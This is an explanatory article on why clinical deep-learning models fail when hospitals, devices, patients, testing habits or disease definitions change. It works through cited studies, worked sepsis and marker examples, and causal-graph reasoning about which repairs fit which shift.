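# Robustness of deep networks in health care: changed inputs, their practical stakes and the causal approach

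## What it means for a clinical model to meet inputs it was not trained on

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following written rules. Researchers have built such networks to find fractures on X-rays, grade biopsies and estimate which patients on a ward are about to deteriorate. A network can do well on data like those it learned from but badly on data that differ, sometimes in ways a doctor would barely notice. Robustness usually means that a network's performance holds up when its inputs change.

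In *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020) wrote that a lack of robustness in deep neural networks (DNNs) "hinders the application of DNNs to critical decision making tasks", and gave health care as their example. They were claiming both that networks break when their inputs change, which anyone can test on a computer, and that this keeps networks out of clinics, which can only be settled by evidence of how hospitals and regulators behave. They ran experiments on the first claim but offered no evidence for the second.

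The second claim is still made. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) calls robustness a prerequisite for widespread medical use, and participants in *Understanding AI adoption in healthcare organisations* raised doubts about whether performance would last across time, populations and settings. But Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) offer other explanations for low uptake in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. They agree that very few prediction models reach routine use, and they blame small samples, incomplete reporting, a lack of fair evaluation and the absence of any clear link to a decision that a clinician has to make. A model without such a link goes unused even if it is robust, so the claim is best treated as a hypothesis.

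### How a network learns, and what a held-out test measures

Training starts with labelled examples, such as chest X-rays that radiologists have marked "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The network passes an image's pixel values through layers of arithmetic, which use adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them, and produces a probability. A formula called the loss measures how far the probability is from the label, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. After many rounds, the outputs match the labels well.

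Training does not distinguish a shadow on the lung from the typeface that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. If most of the pneumonia cases came from that hospital, relying on the typeface also lowers the loss. Such a feature is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere.

Developers usually hold back a random portion of their data and test the finished network on it. A good result shows little more than that the network has not just memorised its training examples. Collins and colleagues object to calling the training and test portions independent, since both come from the same source. Both portions involve the same staff, the same scanners and the same typeface on the images, so a shortcut that works in one works in the other.

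*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to detect hip fractures from a set of 17,587 X-rays. Its AUROC on a random test portion was 0.78. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The AUROC dropped to 0.67 when investigators compared fracture patients only with others of similar age, sex, body mass index, pain and history of falls, and to 0.52 when they also matched on the scanner and the priority of the order. Age and a recent fall are fair clues to a fracture, but the make of the scanner is not, and a random split could not have revealed that the network relied on it.

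Shortcuts of this kind are readily available to models. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a test set for prostate cancer models, de Jong and colleagues examined ten networks that turn pathology slides into numerical summaries. For nine of them, the summaries could be used to identify which medical centre a slide came from with 93 to 99% accuracy.

How much performance a model loses at centres it was not trained on varies considerably, and its score at familiar centres is a poor guide to the loss. *nnFoundation* (2026) reports scores for networks that outline structures in three-dimensional scans, where 1 means perfect overlap with the reference outline. At familiar centres, one network scored 0.882 with prior training on other scans and 0.876 without it, too small a difference to favour either version. At a centre left out of training, the scores were 0.833 and 0.796. A network of another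 design, also without prior training, fell from 0.789 to 0.581.

### Why adding distortions leaves gaps

Engineers can distort the training images on purpose so that the network learns to ignore the distortion, a remedy called data augmentation. It works well against changes that someone anticipated, but it is less reliable against an unseen manipulation, a type of change that was absent from the training data.

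Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits. A network trained on centred digits misread digits that were shifted vertically or horizontally. Adding vertically shifted digits to the training data improved performance on vertical shifts but made performance on horizontal shifts worse than it was with no augmentation. A wider network did no better. In a convolutional network, which is designed to tolerate shifts, training on vertical shifts still worsened performance on horizontal ones, but here training on horizontal shifts made little difference to performance on vertical ones.

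Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found the same pattern in photographs of everyday objects. Networks trained on one distortion beat human observers on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, which changes every pixel's brightness by a random amount. The two types of noise look much alike to people. The researchers then trained a network on every distortion in their set except one type of noise. It classified 11 to 14% of images with that noise correctly, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

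*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) proposes that augmentation helps when it makes at least a small part of the training data look like the test data. If so, augmentation should sometimes help across hospitals too, and sometimes it does. Mai and Hall (2025), in *Noise Injection*, trained a model on 509 chest X-rays from one Spanish medical network to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia, then tested it on 849 images from the United States and Germany. Adding four common types of image noise during training raised the AUROC on these outside images from 0.827 to 0.879, but lowered it on images from the Spanish network from 0.886 to 0.858. When they instead drew the COVID-19 and pneumonia images from unrelated medical networks, noise still helped, but a large gap between inside and outside results remained, as one would expect if the model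 could now tell the two diseases apart by the source of the images.

Zhang and colleagues are right that no one can augment training data against every possible change, but augmentation can still be useful in medicine. Its value depends on how closely the added distortions resemble the real differences between sites.

### Three meanings of one word

In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 publications and found that authors use "robustness" to mean eight distinct things. Three of these meanings matter most here because writers switch between them without saying so.

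An adversarial perturbation is a change computed to make a network fail. The attacker works out which direction raises the loss for each pixel and moves the pixel that way by an amount too small to see. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) limits the change to each pixel to 4 steps on a brightness scale of 255. Faulty equipment is very unlikely to produce such a pattern.

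Other input changes are visible, as when an image is blurred or off-centre, or a nurse records pain on a scale of 1 to 5 when the training data used 1 to 10. They aren't intended to cause harm, and an engineer can usually describe them in a line of code. Balendran and colleagues found that, in medical work, robustness most often means robustness to changes of this kind.

A change of hospital or population is harder to specify. The equipment, staff, patient mix and referral habits may all differ at once, and the difference can't be written as a line of code.

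Success with one of these problems need not carry over to another. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 image models through 213 test conditions. They first had to deal with a confusion in the usual comparisons, which is that a more accurate model tends to score higher on every test, altered or not. So they fitted a curve β that predicts a model's accuracy on changed data from its accuracy on ordinary data, and counted only the excess:

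ρ = (accuracy on changed data) − β(accuracy on ordinary data)

A model with ρ = 0 is exactly as robust as its general quality would suggest. By this measure, robustness to artificial changes such as noise, blur and adversarial perturbations often gave little or no protection against natural ones, such as a new set of photographs collected by other people. Among the exceptions, models with adversarial training gained an average of 6.7 percentage points of ρ on neighbouring video frames, though they tended to be less accurate on those frames than ordinary models. Only more diverse training data helped against several kinds of natural change, and even that left most of the gap open.

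The finding comes from everyday photographs and may not hold for medical images, but it bears on the sentence from Zhang and colleagues. Their opening paragraph moves from networks that tiny perturbations can fool to health care, then illustrates the point with shifted digits. Results on perturbations or shifted digits are at best indirect evidence of how a model will perform at a second hospital.

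### A sepsis model in a second hospital

Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) describe a fictional case in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*. Researchers build a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. The model is accurate and passes its checks at the hospital where they developed it, but its predictions go wrong at another hospital. The input data there have a different distribution, so the team tries importance weighting, which gives more influence to training patients who resemble the new hospital's patients, but this barely helps. Someone then notices that the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient.

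Reweighting could not have worked, because it requires a given reading to mean the same thing in both places and to differ only in how often it occurs. Here the meaning had changed, so the fix was to convert the new monitor's readings to the old monitor's scale.

Although this case is invented, the mechanism is real. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* found that differences in measurement substantially affected how well models predicted once in use. Van Calster and colleagues add that even a better instrument can make a model worse, because the model learned its weights from the old instrument's measurements.

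In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have sepsis. A model raises an alarm when it estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 10% or more, and higher readings raise that estimate.

| | Original monitors | New monitors read low | New monitors read high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis caught | 80 | 50 | 90 |
| Sepsis missed | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| False alarms | 90 | 27 | 270 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 90% |
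| Specificity | 90% | 97% | 70% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 65% | 25% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. When monitors read low, positive predictive value rises, so the nurses might well think the model had improved, even though 30 more patients with sepsis go without a warning.

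A missed case can mean late antibiotics and, at worst, death. A false alarm leads to blood tests and perhaps a needless course of drugs, and it makes staff less willing to answer the next alarm. The alarm threshold should reflect how much worse one harm is than the other. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through the arithmetic for ovarian tumours. A surgeon who performs extensive surgery on every woman whose risk of cancer is at least 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and so treats the benefit of a necessary operation as nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. Clinicians they consulted in different countries put the right threshold anywhere from 5% to 40%, so this weighting is a medical judgement on which reasonable people differ.

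At the same rate, each false alarm in the sepsis ward cancels a ninth of a caught case. The original monitors then score 80 − 10 = 70, monitors that read high score 90 − 30 = 60, and monitors that read low score 50 − 3 = 47. Both errors do damage, but with this weighting reading low does more.

AUROC might not reflect any of this. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it stays the same if the new monitors move every patient's estimated risk up or down without changing the order. But the shift breaks calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% turn out to have sepsis. The 2024 guidance gives an example using its cancer model. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the model's predictions would then lead to advice against extensive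 surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a place or period not used to build it. It would have caught the fault before anyone relied on the alarms, provided the testers checked calibration. Much research never includes such a test. In the meta-analysis *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis*, nearly half the studies came from single centres.

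### Drawing the monitor into the picture

The statisticians in the story saw that the inputs had changed and still chose the wrong repair, because a change in the inputs can have several causes. Butler and colleagues argue that they needed a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. For the sepsis ward a simple one would be:

sepsis → vital signs → recorded readings ← monitor

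An arrow from one variable to another means that setting the first to a different value, while holding everything else fixed, would change the probabilities of the second's values. The graph shows that a new monitor changes the readings but not the patient's condition.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes while leaving other mechanisms intact. Suppose the first hospital had kept its newest monitors for its sickest patients. The causal graph would then also have an arrow from sepsis to monitor, and a model could use the newer device's signature as a shortcut for predicting sepsis. If management puts the same new monitor at every bed, both the arrow and the shortcut disappear, but sepsis still affects the heart as it did before.

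Zhang and colleagues sort the causes of an input into the answer to be predicted, the factors that someone could alter artificially, and everything else. They define a valid manipulation as one that intervenes only on the alterable factors, which their network, deep CAMA, represents separately. A swapped monitor fits this definition well. Adversarial perturbations fit it less well. Zhang and colleagues first describe them as a special case, but then warn that such attacks depend on the true answer and may change it. A new hospital fits only in part. If it also admits older patients, or more patients with sepsis, then the answer and its background causes have shifted too, and the definition doesn't cover those changes. Butler and colleagues consider such combined changes more common than not in health care.

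## How clinical data change between places, times and instruments

Several things besides the monitor can change when a model moves to another hospital or stays in use for a few years. Butler and colleagues sort these changes into those that come from the patients, from the way staff select, treat and measure them, and from the definitions behind the records. They offer these categories as an aid to thinking, and some changes fit more than one.

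A model turns whatever numbers it receives into a probability and cannot detect these changes itself, so people have to check for them. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes comparisons they can make. The quickest is between recent inputs and the training inputs. Staff can also look at the model's outputs, for example to see whether it now flags twice as many patients. Comparing predictions with patients' later outcomes is the most informative check, but those outcomes may take months or years to arrive.

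### Different patients

When a hospital uses a model trained on elderly patients for younger ones, the inputs differ, but a given set of test results may still mean the same thing. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, looked for such changes in the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted death in hospital within two weeks, and they compared its outputs between groups, so they did not need to know who had died. Among patients under 65, the shift grew as age fell. Patients arriving from nursing homes or other acute hospitals also differed from the rest, but the study detected no difference between men and women.

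The disease may also become more common. Guan and colleagues describe a model trained where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used where 20% do. If sepsis looks the same in both hospitals, the odds of sepsis for any given set of readings are 2.25 times higher in the second. When the model estimates a patient's risk at 30%, the actual risk is about 49%. The AUROC does not reveal this error. Patients' readings will look worse on average, but they would also look worse if the patients were merely frailer, so outcomes are needed to tell the two apart.

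General practitioners refer only some patients to hospital, and these tend to be sicker. Butler and colleagues point out that a model built on hospital admissions may therefore give the wrong risks in primary care, where patients are earlier in the course of their disease. Correcting for the difference in prevalence would not be enough, because an illness in its first days may not yet produce the signs the model learned to use.

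Some differences between patients have nothing to do with the disease but still affect a model's inputs. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which reports the views of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator, gives a hypothetical example. A model that analyses speech for early signs of Alzheimer's disease is trained on native English speakers from one region. When the health service uses it nationally, it flags people with other accents as cognitively impaired.

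A change in the patients can also make a model look better. In *dashi*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) studied 2.57 million emergency calls from the Valencia region of Spain, using dispatchers' notes to predict which calls involved an immediate threat to life. Their models did unusually well on calls from 2020, whichever years they were trained on. The researchers attribute this to lockdown, which reduced the variety of injuries and routine emergencies, making the task easier. Monitoring only for drops in performance would have missed this change.

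### The same patient, measured differently

Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A clinic can measure weight and height or ask patients to report them. In *Using random-forest multiple imputation to address bias of self-reported anthropometric measures*, Belgian researchers found that 15% of people were obese by self-report but 22% by measurement. Self-report identified only 69% of the people who were obese by measurement. The equivalent figure in a Malaysian screening programme was 89%, according to *Measurement accuracy and reliability of self-reported versus measured weight and height*. The Malaysian researchers used a lower cut-off for obesity, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the error differs between populations.

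Californian students understated their BMI by 0.75 on average in *The accuracy of self-reported height, weight and BMI*. *Improving the accuracy of self-reported height and weight in surveys* reviews earlier research and notes that people with a higher BMI are the ones who tend to under-report their weight. Adding 0.75 to every self-reported BMI would therefore correct too little for them and too much for others. A better correction would need a sample of people whose height and weight staff had both asked for and measured.

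Flat corrections do work for some instruments. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages on the scalp relative to a reference voltage, which can drift. Butler and colleagues explain that this drift adds a similar amount to the readings from neighbouring electrodes. If two electrodes should read *a* and *b* and the drift is *d*, then (*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *d*) = *a* − *b*. Subtracting one reading from the other removes the drift, even if its size is unknown.

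When a measurement relies on a person's judgement, the error depends on who makes it. The Glasgow coma scale, which runs from 3 to 15, adds up points for a patient's eye opening, speech and movement. In *Inter‐rater Reliability of the Glasgow Coma Scale Between Triage and Resuscitation Nurses*, pairs of nurses with standardised training gave identical totals only 65.3% of the time. Most of their disagreements must have been small, because weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.96 out of 1. Paramedics and emergency physicians agreed less when scoring children with head injuries, with kappa between 0.35 and 0.69 in the studies that *Interobserver reliability and diagnostic accuracy of prehospital triage* reviews. Part of that gap may come from the different ways of calculating kappa. Staff cannot score speech at all in patients with a breathing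 tube, as Fischer, Rüegg and colleagues (2010) point out in *Inter-rater reliability of the Full Outline of UnResponsiveness score*. If one hospital leaves the score blank and another enters the minimum, a model will receive different data for the same patient.

The choice of pain scale can depend on the patient's condition. According to *The pain, agitation, and delirium practice guidelines for adult critically ill patients*, patients who can communicate commonly rate their own pain from 0 to 10, and a score above 3 usually triggers treatment. For those who can't, the guidelines recommend two scales on which staff score behaviour, one from 3 to 12 and the other from 0 to 8. When nurses applied both to patients with burns in *Person-Centred Pain Measurement in the ICU*, background pain averaged 3.7 on the first and 1.0 on the second. If a record doesn't name the scale, a pain score of 3 could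 mean no sign of pain on the 3 to 12 scale or pain just below the usual level for treatment on the self-rated scale. A rise in the average score may likewise mean that patients are in more pain or that the ward has switched scales.

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial AI product that scores mammograms from 0 to 100 for suspicion of cancer. They ran it on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips, and Philips scores remained about 10 points lower on average after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women. With the same threshold for all three makes, the product flagged 23.5% of the Siemens mammograms but only 5.0% of the Philips ones. It caught 66% of the cancers on Philips machines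 and about 90% on each of the others.

Giving each machine its own threshold raised the Philips figure to 77%. That figure is uncertain because it rests on only 35 cancers, but it suggests the scale of the scores was not the only problem. A company executive told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

A software update to the same machine can have a similar effect. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a study in which an update to mammography equipment tripled the rate at which an unchanged AI system recalled women for further tests. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* reports that, after an ultrasound software update, some breast cancer models generalised well and others poorly.

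These changes often show up in the outputs before anyone knows the diagnoses. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, tested a breast cancer network on three makes of scanner absent from its training data. The AUROC held up, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity moved substantially. They corrected this by rescaling the scores from each new scanner until their distribution matched that from the original one. The method needed images from only about 250 women and no diagnoses. It requires the women at both sites to have similar risks, because if cancer were really more common at the new site, matching the distributions would hide the difference.

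### Who gets tested, admitted and treated

Hospital records include only the patients clinicians decided to see and the measurements they decided to take. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) describes 707 patients of an American hospital. All had a blood pressure reading, but over 99% had no result for C-reactive protein or homocysteine, two blood tests that are not part of routine screening. Clinicians order such tests when they have a reason to, so a missing result often means that they were not worried about the patient.

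A model can use missing values as clues. In *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), which concerns bloodstream infections from tubes in large veins, missing values were informative about patients' outcomes. But the researchers warn that this relies on stable recording habits. If a hospital began to judge nurses on whether they ticked a box for every routine check, the blanks would disappear and the model would lose the clue. Clinicians may also change what they record in response to the model itself. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) calls such changes "missingness shift". They can occur when a test becomes routine, because the absence of a result no longer means what it did, even though the patients and the test are the same. Counting the blanks in each column every month would reveal the change.

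In Toronto, a change in testing habits affected the model more than a new test did. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, and Subasri and colleagues detected no shift. They did detect shifts at another hospital when the number of tests changed for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of clotting. The model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Because their detector works from the model's outputs, it would miss a change in troponin values that barely affected the predictions. That is arguably a strength for monitoring this model, but the new test could still have harmed other models.

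Admission rules can make two unrelated conditions look related. Butler and colleagues describe this problem for a model that predicts readmission with heart failure and uses severe asthma as an input. As a hypothetical example, take 1,000 people, of whom 10% have severe heart failure and 10% have severe asthma, with no link between the two. Then 10 people have both conditions, 90 have only heart failure and 90 have only asthma. Suppose a specialist hospital admits exactly these 190. Only 10 of its 100 patients with asthma have heart failure, but all 90 patients without asthma do, because the hospital admits nobody who has neither condition. A model trained there would associate asthma with a lower risk of heart failure. At a community hospital that also admits 300 people with neither condition, only 23% of the patients without asthma have heart failure, so the model would greatly overestimate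 their risk.

To correct this, Butler and colleagues suggest weighting each training patient by the inverse of their chance of admission, which requires data on people who were not admitted. Weighting would fail outright in this example, because it cannot add to the data the 810 people whom the specialist hospital never sees. As an alternative, they mention relying on outside knowledge that the two conditions are unrelated.

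Prescriptions raise a similar problem. Butler and colleagues imagine two clinics that prescribe donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. The first prescribes it only when symptoms are advanced, and the second as soon as they appear. At the first clinic, a prescription is a good predictor of severe dementia within two years. A model that learned this would overestimate the risk of patients at the second clinic, although the disease progresses no faster there. Butler and colleagues recommend leaving out the prescription and relying on a blood marker that they expect to be stable, unless data from the second clinic are available in advance. A new treatment or vaccine can also change the course of a disease. According to *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*, a model trained on data from COVID-19 patients before vaccination would dangerously overestimate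 deaths afterwards.

More sensitive diagnosis can change clinical records without changing anyone's health. Suppose four patients with early-stage cancer live for 10, 9, 8 and 4 years, and three with late-stage cancer live for 3, 2 and 1. A better scan shows that the cancer had already spread in the patient who lives for 4 years, so doctors now record it as late-stage. Average survival rises from 7.75 years to 9 in the early group and from 2 years to 2.5 in the late group, although nobody lives longer. This is called the "Will Rogers" phenomenon, after the American humorist who joked that migrants from Oklahoma to California had raised the average intelligence of both states. A model that learned survival by stage before the new scan will be too pessimistic about both groups after it. One sign of the phenomenon is that survival improves in every stage but not overall.

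### When the definition changes

The outcome a model predicts also depends on how it is defined. In 2016 an international group replaced the Sepsis-2 criteria, which centred on signs of inflammation, with Sepsis-3, which centres on failing organs. A patient with a fever and a fast pulse but healthy organs could count as a sepsis case under the old criteria but not the new ones, even though the patient's body and readings are the same.

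A check on the inputs would not detect the change in definition, and neither would a check on the outputs, because the model still predicts sepsis as previously defined. The change appears only when someone compares the predictions with the new labels, and the model then seems to have suddenly got worse. Whether it has depends partly on which definition the hospital wants it to predict. If doctors now treat according to Sepsis-3, a model of Sepsis-2 is out of date, however accurately it predicts Sepsis-2.

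Published classifications disagree about how to categorize a change in the definition of a disease. Rotalinti and colleagues classify differing sepsis definitions as a change in the frequency of the outcome, but revised diagnostic criteria as a change in the relationship between inputs and outcome. Fernández-Narro and colleagues note that a new sepsis definition changes what cases look like. The same revision can have all of these effects, which is a good reason to record its cause as well as the statistical change it produces.

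New diseases have no definition at first. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own in the international ICD-10 system until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A model trained on records from those months would learn a version of "pneumonia" that included an unknown number of COVID-19 cases.

Examining records with and without a diagnosis separately can expose problems with labels. Fernández-Narro and colleagues simulated 96,000 records of tests for diabetes in pregnancy, with inconsistent coding in the first two years. Many records labeled as cases in those years showed low blood sugar, while the records of women without the diagnosis looked stable throughout. Models trained on the badly coded years did poorly on later ones. The simulation shows that the method can find a large error of a known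 kind, which the researchers had planted, but real coding errors may be subtler.

### Why several changes arrive together

Equipment, patients and clinical habits change together from one hospital to another. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) lists the changes in technology, population and clinical behaviour between training and test data for six imaging tasks. Every task had at least two changes, and two tasks had at least six.

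One event can also cause several changes. When the COVID-19 pandemic suspended cancer screening, cancers went undetected for longer. Rotalinti and colleagues describe how, when services resumed, there were more cases to find and more of them were advanced. Prevalence and severity therefore changed at the same time in the data to which models were applied. Similarly, a more sensitive test finds more cases, which alters the recorded prevalence and the mix of stages, and may then alter who gets treatment.

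When data change in several ways at once, the most visible change may not be the one that makes a network fail. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a network that predicts from ultrasound images of infants' kidneys which children will need surgery for a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random test portion of the data. When they ran it on new patients without showing clinicians the results, it flagged every kidney and its AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance.

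The team found three differences: the new patients were younger (35 weeks old on average instead of 61), more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side, and the new images were PNG files, whereas the training images were JPEGs. The differences in age and side were statistically significant, so the team added both to the model, but the AUROC only reached 0.51. Converting the new images to JPEG raised it to 0.85. Age and side contributed almost nothing after that, since the model without them scored 0.84.

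After the fix, the network ranked the children well again but still raised far too many false alarms at the old threshold. Its specificity was only 32%, compared with 69% on the original test. The team then retrained it with the new patients included, and specificity reached 54% on a further group.

### How tables of measurements differ from images

Zhang and colleagues say their causal approach suits "general measurement data" as well as standard classification tasks. In medicine, such data are usually a table of vital signs, laboratory values and scores, with one row per patient.

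A scanner produces all the pixels of an image in one process, so a new scanner or a software update tends to change them all in related ways. The pixels also have no individual meaning. Columns in a table can change separately, because each has its own unit, instrument or observer, and reasons for missing values. For example, a laboratory may change its troponin test on the same day that a ward starts asking patients for their weight instead of measuring it, and neither change affects the blood pressure column.

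Tables can be easier to repair than images. If the temperature column has switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit, an analyst can convert it with a formula and leave the other columns alone. Few scanner changes can be corrected so simply. But faults in a table may be harder to see. A radiologist might well spot a blurred or oddly bright image, while a pain score of 3 looks normal on any scale. Checking one column at a time could also miss a change in the relationship between columns. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of age and obesity, whose relationship can change as diets do.

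Data augmentation quickly becomes impractical for tabular data. If staff can record each of 20 columns in an old way or a new way, the training data would have to cover 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. A causal model that describes how each column is produced needs only 20 descriptions, and can change one without changing the others. This makes the causal approach attractive for measurement data, but it assumes that the columns change independently. A new records system might alter most of them at once, as probably happened in Valencia, where a change of protocols and storage system in 2014 abruptly altered the text of the emergency calls.

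Like tables of clinical data, images can contain traces of human decisions. Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before photographing it. Butler and colleagues explain that a model may learn to associate the ink with cancer and then fail at a clinic where doctors mark skin differently. The ink acts like another column of data that records a doctor's suspicion, and a causal model has to treat it separately from the mole.

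The requirements differ from one change to the next:

| Shift | Example | What a causal model must represent |
|---|---|---|
| Age and background | A model of elderly patients used on younger ones | Age as a cause of disease and of test results, with a different age distribution at each site |
| Prevalence | Sepsis in 20% of patients instead of 10% | How common the disease is, separately from how it produces symptoms |
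| Severity and referral | A hospital model used in primary care | The stage of the illness, and a referral decision that depends on it |
| Observer or self-report | BMI from a questionnaire; coma scores from paramedics | The true value and the recorded value as two variables, with an error that can depend on the true value and the observer |
| Choice of scale | Pain from 0 to 10 or from 3 to 12 | The scale in use, and the patient's condition as a cause of that choice |
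| Device or software | A mammography update that triples recalls | The device and software version as causes of the image but not of the disease |
| Drifting reference | Wandering EEG voltage | An offset that neighbouring electrodes share |
| Testing habits | A change in the number of D-dimer tests | The decision to test and the reasons for it, separately from the result |
| Admission rules | Asthma that seems to protect against heart failure | Admission as an effect of both conditions, plus data or outside knowledge about people not admitted |
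| Treatment policy | Donepezil prescribed early or late | The clinic's policy and the state of the disease as separate causes of the prescription |
| More sensitive diagnosis | The Will Rogers phenomenon | The true extent of the disease separately from the recorded stage, which also depends on the scan |
| Definition | Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3; COVID-19 recorded as pneumonia | The patient's condition separately from the label, and the rule or code in force on that date |

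## What causal theory says about which predictions survive a change

Clinical data can change in at least a dozen ways, but statisticians sort the changes into a few types according to which probabilities move. Write X for the inputs to a model and Y for the outcome it predicts. P(X) describes how common each set of inputs is, and P(Y) how common the outcome is. P(Y|X) is the chance of the outcome for a patient with given inputs. P(X|Y) describes what the inputs look like in patients who have the outcome and in patients who don't. The rules of probability allow two ways of putting these together:

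P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Changing one factor at a time gives four types of shift. A covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y|X), as when patients are older but their test results mean the same thing. A concept shift changes P(Y|X) but not P(X), as when a new treatment protocol changes outcomes for patients with the same results. A label shift changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y), as when a disease becomes rarer but looks the same in those who have it. An anti-causal features shift, as Butler and colleagues call it, changes P(X|Y) but not P(Y). Measurement shifts are of this type, since a new scanner produces different images of the same disease.

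The types describe how the data changed but don't explain why. Butler and colleagues show that a covariate shift can arise from several causal graphs. P(Y|X) can likewise change because the disease process changed, because an unrecorded cause became more common, or because admission rules distort the records. Each of these causes needs a different fix.

### One detector and three changes

All the numbers in this example are invented. A blood marker follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in healthy patients and on 2 in sick ones. An alarm sounds when the reading is above 1, which gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 84%. One patient in ten is sick, and 37% of alarms are correct. For a single patient with reading x, Bayes' rule gives:

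odds of disease after the test = odds before the test × e^(2x − 2)

The last term is how many times more likely the reading is in a sick patient than in a healthy one. When the reading is 1, this term equals 1, so the risk stays at 10%. When the reading is 2, the term is 7.4 and the risk rises to 45%.

Suppose the prevalence falls to 2%. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but only 10% of alarms are now correct, because there are more healthy patients for each sick one. The hospital can correct the predicted risks with Bayes' rule. The odds before the test drop from 1/9 to 1/49, so it multiplies every patient's odds by 9/49, and a reading of 2 then means a risk of 13%. This corrects the risks but doesn't improve the detector. A ward that wants an alarm at a risk of 10% has to raise the threshold to about 1.85, where it catches only 56% of sick patients.

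Now suppose that the prevalence stays at 10% but a new device reads 1 unit higher for everyone. Sensitivity rises to 98% and specificity falls to 50%. Adjusting for prevalence with Bayes' rule doesn't help, because the prevalence hasn't changed. An analyst who saw the alarm rate climb from 23% to 55% and blamed it on more disease would conclude that 57% of patients were sick, and would then give a patient with a reading of 2 a risk of 91%, when the true risk is 10%. Subtracting 1 from every reading makes the predictions correct again.

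Without outcomes, it can be hard to tell which repair to use. Suppose the hospital knows only that its average reading has risen from 0.2 to 0.4. The prevalence might have doubled to 20%, or the device might read 0.2 too high. A reading of 1, which originally meant a 10% risk, would mean 20% in the first case and 7% in the second, so the repairs move the estimate in opposite directions. More disease would also spread the readings out slightly, but an analyst could use that clue only by trusting the exact shape of the curves.

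Observed outcomes help correct predictions, but they can also hide why the predictions were wrong. A statistician who has them can scale all the odds until predicted and observed risks agree. With the device that reads 1 unit too high, dividing the odds by 7.4 gives exactly the right risks. The correction is exact because of the particular bell curves in this example, and it is equivalent to falsely assuming that the prevalence is 1.5%. If half the beds still have the old device, a single adjustment for the whole hospital will be wrong at every bed.

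Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to recalibrating a model before asking why its predicted risks are wrong. They imagine a model of cancer recurrence from Hospital A that predicts the wrong risks at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the original model is the better choice there. They concede that finding the cause takes expertise and data that a hospital may not have, but argue that even a partial explanation is useful because it also applies to other hospitals with the same practice.

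The third change is in how clinics prescribe a drug. Suppose the model also uses the prescription record and predicts severe disease, which still affects 10% of patients. The first clinic gives the drug late, to 60% of severe cases and 10% of other patients. The second clinic starts it early and stops it once the disease is advanced, so 20% of severe cases and 50% of other patients are taking it. Among patients with the same disease status, the prescription doesn't depend on the marker.

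| Patient with a marker reading of 1 | On the drug | Not on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from a model trained at the first clinic | 40% | 5% |
| True risk at the second clinic | 4% | 15% |
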